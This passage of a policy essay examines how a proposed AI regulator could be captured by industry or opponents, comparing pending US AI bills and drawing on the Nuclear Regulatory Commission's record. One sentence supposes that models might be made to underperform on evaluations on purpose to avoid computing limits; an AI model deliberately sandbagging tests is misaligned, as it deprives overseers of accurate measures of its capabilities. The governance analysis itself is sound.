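This still holds in late 2026, because Congress has not given any agency that authority. The FTC can act against one company at a time. In 2021, for instance, it made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition algorithms built with users' photos without proper consent. The FTC might also pursue an AI company that broke a public promise about safety. But it would need to show that the company had broken the law, and training a large model is not in itself illegal.

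Brookings also objected that the First Amendment might protect a company's right to train a model on lawfully obtained data. No court has had to decide this question in the case of a pause, because no government has imposed one.

The article's claims about enforcement are less convincing now. Inspectors could find the large data centres that frontier training now needs. The article's claim that violations would be nearly impossible to detect without a whistleblower, because data and computing power were readily accessible, may be true of small models.

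### Too slow for medicine, too weak for models

In his June 2026 essay on AI policy, Amodei wrote that for products developed with AI's help, he was more concerned that regulators would slow progress than that they would miss important risks. He argued that the FDA assumes a new drug probably won't work and may well be unsafe. He expects AI to produce more drugs that work well, and wants the agency to decide now what evidence it would need to accept computer predictions in place of some animal tests, or simulated patients in place of some control groups.

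He wants stricter, aviation-style rules for the models themselves. The compulsory tests for his four named risks would apply to models above a computing threshold, and developers would also have to protect the weights from theft and report safety incidents promptly. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorised and inspected.

These positions are compatible because a regulator can withdraw a bad drug, but nobody can recall a stolen model. The positions also suit Anthropic, which would sell more AI to drug companies if approvals were faster. Drug companies would benefit from looser standards too, so regulators should insist on evidence that a simulation predicts results in real patients before accepting it.

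Amodei also sees a danger in writing detailed rules early. When Anthropic set its own safety requirements, he says, unimportant ones could take up 95% of the effort, while some of the biggest risks were not on the list. A legislature cannot correct its rules as easily as a company can correct its own list.

### Three proposals in Congress

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare the three proposals before Congress in early December. Each would put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, which is a recent change. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that in September Senate negotiators wanted to combine a power to block models with an override of state laws.

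Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive proposal. It sets no binding federal safety standards and relies on private "independent verification organisations" to assess developers. Trahan introduced the original in July with Jay Obernolte, a Republican who has not joined the new version. In Capitol Releases' coverage of the original bill, Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom supports this approach, argued that fixed rules cannot keep up with AI but a competitive market of verifiers could.

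Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act also uses private verifiers, but it would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Schiff had called placing "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas.

The SAFE AI Act, a draft by two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable if their models took unintended actions against other people. The bill would also provide due process, civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping,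 Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

The SAFE AI Act would also let the federal AI testing centre limit how fast a company's models improve, or how much computing power and other resources go into them. The centre could require "meaningful human oversight" of research too. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

Most of these measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once. If Congress passed the bill in early 2027, the new standards and most of the evaluators would not be in place until about the middle of 2028. Until then, the secretary would have to decide without them whether to halt a model.

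### Who could capture each body, and what could they block?

| Design | Who tests models | Likeliest route to capture | What a captured body could block | If it fails to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing sector regulators | No one tests general-purpose models | Firms or professions in the sector | AI products in one sector | Training continues; products that need approval wait |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Private verifiers | Developers, through the verifiers | Individual models | Models probably go ahead |
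| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | Whoever controls approvals | Release of every new advanced model | Release stops |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators | The president, through the commerce secretary | Internal use, release and the pace of development | At first, development continues without an emergency order |
| Amodei's proposal | Government or private testers | Developers or the president, depending on the testers | Models, on four grounds | New models may wait for a test |

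Private verifiers make capture by opponents harder but capture by industry easier. If a verifier opposed to AI failed every model, developers could go to another. But if developers choose and pay their verifiers, a strict one may lose customers to a lenient one. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a similar plan, points out that there are only about five frontier laboratories, so government testing could be faster and more independent.

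Opponents could undermine a market for verifiers by controlling who may enter it. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have had the federal centre license verifiers, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. If a similar centre licensed no firms, and developers needed a verifier's report before release, no model could be released because, as with the empty ethics board, nobody could carry out the required review.

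The Institute for Security and Technology warns that compulsory testing is effective only if the federal centre can keep up with every frontier release. Under the MONITOR Act, a regulator that fell behind would instead delay every release.

Opponents would gain the most from capturing the SAFE AI Act's power over the pace of development. A regulator could use it to impose a moratorium without a vote in Congress by setting the permitted rate of improvement close to zero. The same power could help industry if a friendly regulator set a limit that only the leading company's rivals would reach. Only the department in Sanders and Casar's superintelligence bill would have more control, because it would decide which companies could build advanced AI at all.

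Amodei's four grounds would limit the objections a captured regulator could openly raise. Officials who wanted to protect teachers' jobs could not reject a model for that reason, though they could still claim to fear a loss of control. A narrow mandate makes such a pretext easier to challenge, because a court can ask for evidence of the risk officials cite.

All three bills place the regulator in the Commerce Department, whose job includes promoting American business. The offshore drilling regulator had a similar conflict of interest before the Deepwater Horizon disaster. The president can also fire the commerce secretary at will, so a new president could quickly make the regulator much stricter or much more lenient.

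A new body is probably necessary if the government is to have a lawful power to stop dangerous models, because sector regulators see only the products built on them. The government would still be involved in AI if all three bills were rejected. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act's approvals as effectively a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. A White House body called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Informal control is easier to capture than a regulator with a legal mandate, because capturing it takes only a change of mind in the White House and a company may have no formal decision to challenge in court.

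## Which rules protect an oversight body from capture?

A legal mandate alone will not stop opponents or companies from capturing a regulator. Legislators have tried several other safeguards, most of which work better against one of these groups than the other. Since 2024, Congress, the president and the Supreme Court have changed many of these safeguards for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, so its recent record is a useful test of them.

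### A narrow mandate that counts benefits

A narrow mandate limits the grounds on which a body may refuse an application. Amodei's four named risks would do this for AI models. The strictest mandates also require the body to approve every application that passes. Christopher Hanson, then chair of the NRC, points out in *Chair Hanson's Views on SECY-24-0083* (2025) that the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to issue a licence once it finds that an applicant has met its requirements. A commissioner who dislikes nuclear power therefore has no legal ground for refusing a reactor that qualifies, although the commission also writes many of the requirements.

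If a mandate mentions only harm, officials have no reason to care about the benefits lost when they refuse approval, and they already have reason to fear blame for an accident. Requiring them to weigh benefits as well should make capture by opponents harder. But it may make capture by industry easier, as the offshore drilling regulator's conflict of interest suggests, because a company can argue that the benefits of its product excuse the risks.

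Counting benefits also broadens a mandate. Hanson objected to a mission statement that mentioned the "benefit of society and the environment", partly because public opinion about what is beneficial can change within a few years. Opponents could use that phrase to argue that a technology benefits nobody. A legislature can avoid this by weighing the benefits itself when it decides how much risk to allow. The regulator then only has to judge whether an applicant stays within the limit.

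### Balanced membership

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires a committee that advises a federal agency to have a fair balance of viewpoints. The agency must also prevent special interests and the official who appoints the members from inappropriately influencing the advice. The act guards against capture by campaigners as well as by company scientists. The judge who blocked Kennedy's appointees to the vaccine committee relied on the act.

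The act, however, covers only bodies that give advice, not regulators that make decisions. Judges have disagreed about whether a court can enforce such a vague standard. It is also unclear what a committee should balance. The law behind the fetal tissue board, for example, specified some members' professions but not their opinions. If a committee has equal numbers of committed supporters and committed opponents, anyone in between will decide the outcome. It may be better to choose people with no prior commitment, as the city manager did in Cambridge.

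An official who dislikes a committee can also use it less. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to shrink its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of safety experts, to the legal minimum and to focus the panel on licensing issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy" (*Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Federal Register, 2025).

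### Filling vacancies

An empty board can stop work as effectively as a hostile one, as researchers who wanted federal money for IVF learned in the 1980s. From January 2017 to March 2022, the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals from federal employees, had too few members to decide cases, and thousands of appeals piled up.

A law can let members stay until their successors arrive, let fewer members make decisions, or let someone else fill a seat that has been empty for, say, 90 days. These rules protect mainly against opponents when companies need the body's permission to act, and mainly against industry when the body's job is to punish violations.

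Each rule has a drawback. If members can stay on after their terms end, a president who likes them can keep them for years by not nominating replacements. If two members out of five can make decisions, a president can leave the other three seats empty, and the membership will no longer be balanced.

### Protection from dismissal

Congress long protected members of many American regulators from dismissal, so that a new president could not replace them all at once. The FTC's five commissioners served seven-year terms, and the president could remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners without alleging any of these grounds, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

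On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter* by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts held that the Federal Trade Commission exercises executive power, which the Constitution gives to the president, so the president must be able to dismiss its commissioners at will. The court overruled what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed commissioners to be protected from such dismissal.

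The court left open whether Congress can still protect members of bodies that exercise no executive power. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, it let a governor of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, stay in office while her case continues, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). An AI regulator that licensed models, wrote binding rules or fined companies would probably not qualify for an exception. The dissenting justices listed the NRC among the agencies whose leaders a president could now remove without cause. Trump had already dismissed Hanson from it in June 2025.

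Protecting members from dismissal makes captured members as hard to remove as honest ones. Roberts also argued that agencies free from presidential control often become more subservient to Congress. But without this protection, either supporters or opponents of a technology can capture its regulator by persuading the president alone.

The Senate must still confirm new commissioners, so a president can dismiss members faster than he can replace them. DLA Piper warns that dismissals could delay decisions by leaving an agency without a quorum. If AI companies needed a commission's approval for each new model, a president who opposed AI could halt new releases by dismissing the commissioners and not nominating replacements.

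### Published reasons and appeals

If a body must publish its reasons, outsiders can see whether it treats similar applications alike. NRC commissioners sign and publish their votes, so anyone can read why Commissioner Hanson disagreed with his colleagues. The fetal tissue board published vote totals without names, so outsiders could not tell whether the same members had opposed every project.

An appeal lets someone outside the body test its reasons. Officials have an incentive to approve applications if only rejected applicants can appeal, and to refuse them if only objectors can. Letting both appeal removes this bias but slows decisions, which usually hurts the applicant more. Opponents used such delays to their advantage in the dispute over ice-minus bacteria.

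The NRC wants to keep hearings for objectors but make them shorter. In March it proposed a rule (Federal Register, 2026) under which hearings would start as soon as practicable after the commission accepted a challenge, and independent judges would still preside. Orrick's *NRC Proposes to Streamline Contested Hearings in Licensing Proceedings* (2026) reports that the commission expects most contested cases to take 8 to 14 months. Shorter hearings would be harder to use simply for delay, but they could also hurt serious objectors, who may need months to find an expert and study the technical documents.

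### Deadlines with a default outcome

A deadline has little force unless missing it has a consequence. Lawyers call a default that a legislature sets in advance a "hammer". A 1984 American law on hazardous waste required the EPA to write treatment standards and banned companies from burying untreated waste if the agency missed the final deadline.

Tai argues that hammers like this one make companies provide more information, because they want a workable rule before the default takes effect. He also found that the resulting policy was further from what industry wanted. A hammer that favoured industry might likewise encourage opponents to present their evidence early.

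If applications are approved automatically when an oversight body misses its deadline, opponents can't win through delay. The FDA's 30-day rule for new drug trials works this way. But a company could exploit such a rule by submitting more paperwork than officials can review in time. Automatic refusal prevents this but lets opponents block applications with the same tactic. The choice should depend on whether a mistaken approval or a mistaken refusal would be worse. Automatic approval is reasonable for a small trial that doctors can stop, but not for the release of a dangerous model's weights, which can't be undone.

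Neither default helps against a hostile body that works quickly, because a prompt refusal also meets the deadline.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Such a clause helps protect a moratorium from capture by opponents of the technology, because they must win a vote to prolong it. Australia's five-year halt on xenotransplantation trials worked much like this. But renewal can become routine, as it has for the budget clause that blocks trials of heritable embryo editing.

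A sunset clause on a regulator's own powers favours industry, which benefits if renewal fails. In July 2023 a US federal programme to protect high-risk chemical plants from terrorism lapsed after Senator Rand Paul blocked a fast-track renewal, even though the House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it.

### How many people must agree?

If five independent people or bodies must all agree to end a pause in AI development, each is a veto point, meaning that any one of them can block the decision. If ending the pause is justified and each agrees with probability 0.8, the pause ends only 33% of the time (0.8 to the fifth power).

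The pause could instead expire unless the same five all agree to renew it. If the pause is still needed and each independently agrees with probability 0.8, they renew it only 33% of the time. The decision-makers are no better or worse than before, but the new default makes ending a needed pause the common error.

Majority voting makes both errors rare. These figures assume that each of the five has an 80% chance of making the right choice, whether that is to end the pause or to continue it:

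| Rule | Chance that the pause ends when it should | Chance that it ends while still needed |
|---|---|---|
| All five must agree to end it | 33% | 0.03% |
| All five must agree to renew it | 99.97% | 67% |
| A majority decides | 94% | 6% |

Capturing one decision-maker matters most when each has a veto. If opponents controlled one of the five, the pause could never end under the first rule, but a majority would still end it in 82% of the cases where it should end. If industry controlled one, nobody could renew the pause under the second rule, but a majority would still renew it in 82% of the cases where it was needed.

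The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides by majority vote. In February 2012, it voted four to one to license two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Its chairman, Gregory Jaczko, voted against the license and later argued for abandoning nuclear power. If every commissioner had held a veto, he could have blocked the reactors alone.

Real decision-makers read the same evidence and often belong to the same party, so they will agree more often than this calculation implies. If they can vote again each year, and each vote is independent of the last, the chance that all five agree to end the pause at least once in three years rises to 70%. But a pause that needs unanimous renewal every year has only about a 4% chance of being renewed three times in a row, and a developer might train a dangerous model after the first lapse. Someone who thinks that ending a pause too early could be catastrophic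 may therefore reasonably prefer the first rule despite its delays.

### Several evaluators instead of one

In a regulatory market, the government sets the standards and licenses several private evaluators to check whether companies meet them. These evaluators, like the private verifiers in the FRONTIER Act, are harder for opponents to capture, but industry can capture them more easily because companies can choose the most lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade their mortgage securities, and the agencies gave top grades to many that later failed.

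Governments can reduce this danger by choosing and paying the evaluators themselves. Economists tested a similar approach in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. In the experiment, auditors were randomly assigned to factories and paid from a central fund, and other inspectors rechecked some of the readings. The auditors reported pollution much more honestly, and the factories polluted less.

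The AI Futures Project suggests that several assessors estimate the risk from each AI company and that the government use a weighted average of their estimates. The weights would be the same for every company, so officials could not give a critic's estimate more weight for a company they disliked.

An average would still be easier for opponents to manipulate than for industry. Suppose a company may run at most a 1% risk of catastrophe each month, and five assessors have equal weight. Four put the risk at 0.5% and the fifth, who opposes AI, puts it at 10%. The average is 2.4%, so the company fails. If four assessors instead put the risk at 2% and a friendly fifth puts it at zero, the average is 1.6% and the company still fails. The difference arises because an estimate can be far above the limit but cannot be below zero. If the middle estimate were used instead of the average, the fifth assessor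 would not change the result in either example.

### Fixed formulas or expert judgement?

Rules based on a formula leave officials less room to favour one side than rules that depend on judgement. The AI Futures Project's four options for slowing AI include limiting how companies use their computing power and capping the risk each company may create. The computing limits would apply to all frontier companies, so a government could not use them to punish one it disliked. A hostile government could abuse risk assessments more easily, because it is hard to prove that an assessor's judgement was biased. An official could take a bribe to ignore a breach of the computing limits, but investigators could detect this more easily than a biased assessment.

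The same formula can still affect companies differently. For example, the AI Futures Project suggests that companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers. A company with few customers might have to leave many of its chips idle, while a popular one would hardly be affected. Officials could choose the percentage to favor the popular company.

Formulas also measure risk badly. A limit on computing power restrains careful companies as much as reckless ones, and it gives neither a reason to adopt a safer but more expensive design. Companies could evade some of its effects by generating training data before the limit began. If the government adjusted the limit according to test results, companies might make their models underperform on purpose.

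The AI Futures Project thinks a limit on assessed risk is the best system if a government can run it well, but it warns that companies would press assessors to call their models safe. It recommends starting with simpler rules. Starting this way would also help prevent capture, because outsiders cannot judge a new body's honesty until it has a record.

Nuclear regulators face a similar choice. American rules require plants to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable", a standard that assumes any dose may do some harm. A determined official could keep asking for a slightly lower dose, since people can disagree about what is reasonable. In a 2025 order, Trump told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to consider replacing this standard with fixed limits.

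A fixed limit would give opponents less to argue about, but industry would gain a great deal by influencing it. In an executive order, Trump asserted that the assumption behind the current standard lacks a sound scientific basis, but a 2006 review by the National Academies had found it consistent with the evidence.

### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

The NRC began partly as a response to industry influence. Its predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, both promoted and regulated nuclear power. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) describes how, in the 1970s, new campaign groups and ambitious politicians broke up an alliance between that commission, the electricity companies and a congressional committee. A 1974 law separated regulation from promotion and made the NRC responsible only for regulation.

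According to Trump's order, the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that were later completed, but only two of the reactors the NRC has authorised since then have entered commercial operation.

#### Who caused the delay?

Licensing and building a reactor took much longer by the end of the 1970s than in the 1960s. According to a 1981 history by James Quirk and Katsuaki Terasawa, cited in an NRC memorandum (2013), reactors that entered licensing in 1965 took an average of five years and nine months to begin commercial operation. The average rose to seven years and one month for those that entered in 1968, and the forecast for 1970 applicants was more than 12 years.

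Quirk and Terasawa partly blame intervenors, members of the public or groups who contest a licence at a hearing. They found that licensing tended to take longer when intervenors took part. Intervenors may not have caused the whole difference, since they may have chosen the plants with the most serious problems, which would have taken longer to license anyway.

Officials can cause delay even when nobody opposes a project. According to Third Way, a required hearing on Kairos Power's Hermes test reactor added four months and $500,000, although nobody contested the reactor. Breakthrough Institute's *Rethinking Uncontested Mandatory Hearings at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* reports that Dan Dorman, formerly the NRC's most senior staff member, did not believe such formal hearings were necessary for safety. In his order, Trump blames excessive caution about remote risks and the NRC's practice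 of charging applicants by the hour, which brings in more money when reviews take longer. Some caution was justified, particularly after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979.

The third explanation is economic. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) examined five decades of American data and found that later plants of a given design cost more than the first, although companies normally learn to build things more cheaply. More than half of the rise in costs between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" factors, such as supervising workers, rather than from the reactor hardware. According to MIT News, the study found that changes in safety rules could explain some of the extra cost but were only one of many causes.

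Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* argues that regulation was the main problem. Its effect is hard to separate from other causes, because a company may hire extra supervisors and engineers to satisfy safety inspectors. But licensing delays cannot explain the problems of projects that already had their licences. The Vogtle reactors opened in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late and at more than twice their original budget. Another company received a licence for two reactors in South Carolina in 2012 and abandoned them in 2017.

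All three explanations are probably partly true, but none shows that opponents captured the NRC. Intervenors argued their case from outside the commission, and there is no good evidence that people committed to stopping nuclear power controlled its decisions.

#### A new mission

The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024, required the NRC to update its mission statement to include that regulation should be efficient and should not "unnecessarily limit" nuclear energy or its benefits to society. Axios (2024) called this perhaps the act's biggest and most controversial change.

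The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) approved a new mission statement in January 2025, which World Nuclear News' *US NRC adds 'enabling' focus to mission statement* compares with the old one. Under the old statement, the NRC licensed and regulated nuclear materials to provide "reasonable assurance" of adequate protection. Under the new one, it protects the public "by enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear technology.

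Hanson thought that Congress had changed the NRC's mission statement but not the legal test for a licence. An early draft of the bill would have amended the law that established the NRC, but Congress chose not to do that. Hanson pointed out that forbidding "unnecessary" limits implies that some limits are necessary. On his reading, a company could not use the benefits of nuclear power to justify an unsafe reactor.

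Another NRC document interpreted the act more broadly, as a direction to keep nuclear energy's strategic importance in mind. Trump's order went further and told the commission to consider economic and national security benefits as well as safety. Courts may eventually have to decide how much weight the commission can give these benefits in a licensing decision.

#### The 18-month deadlines

Trump also ordered the NRC to set binding deadlines of 18 months for deciding on new reactors and a year for deciding whether to keep existing ones running. If the commission takes too long, a cap will limit the fees it can collect. This mild penalty puts financial pressure on the regulator without automatically approving an unsafe reactor, but an applicant whose review is late still has to wait.

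The NRC has since approved reactors faster. In March 2026 it granted TerraPower a permit to build a reactor in Wyoming, the first commercial one it had approved for construction in nearly a decade (NRC, 2026). It had finished the safety review about eight months ahead of a 27-month estimate (Breakthrough Institute, *The NRC Issues Construction Permit for Terrapower’s Natrium Reactor*, 2026).

Two more permits followed. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, received one for a small reactor at Clinch River after 14 months, four months ahead of schedule (World Nuclear News, *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US*, 2026). In November, the chemical company Dow received one for four small reactors in Texas on an 18-month schedule (World Nuclear News, *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant*, 2026).

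Trump's order cannot explain all of this improvement, because TerraPower's review began a year before he signed it. Mondaq credits reforms by Congress and three administrations over six years. The permits allow only construction, so the companies will need separate licences to operate the reactors.

Faster permits do not guarantee more reactors. Dow has not decided whether to build, and the Tennessee Valley Authority has not announced a construction date and is still negotiating who will share the costs. This fits the economic explanation for the industry's decline. It is too early to judge whether the faster reviews missed any safety problems, because none of these plants is operating.

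The NRC has been slower to rewrite its own rules. Trump wanted the final versions by 23 November 2026, but Murphy (2026), in *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*, reports that the work will continue well into 2027.

#### Do the changes favour industry?

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, argues that Trump's orders have "compromised the political independence and oversight authority" of the NRC, partly because the commission must now submit rule changes to the White House for approval. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told Murphy that the commission still makes its own decisions and will take longer than 18 months if safety requires it.

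The changes mostly favour industry. Shorter hearings, a smaller expert committee and a financial penalty for slow reviews make approval easier and may make mistakes harder to catch. But an elected president ordered many of these changes openly, and Congress had asked for greater efficiency. Showing industry capture would require evidence that, for example, companies persuaded officials to approve a reactor that failed the commission's safety requirements. Nobody has produced such evidence for the three new permits.

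Some of the changes also give the industry no permanent protection. A president who opposed nuclear power could use the White House's control over new rules to delay them, and try to dismiss commissioners who kept approving reactors.
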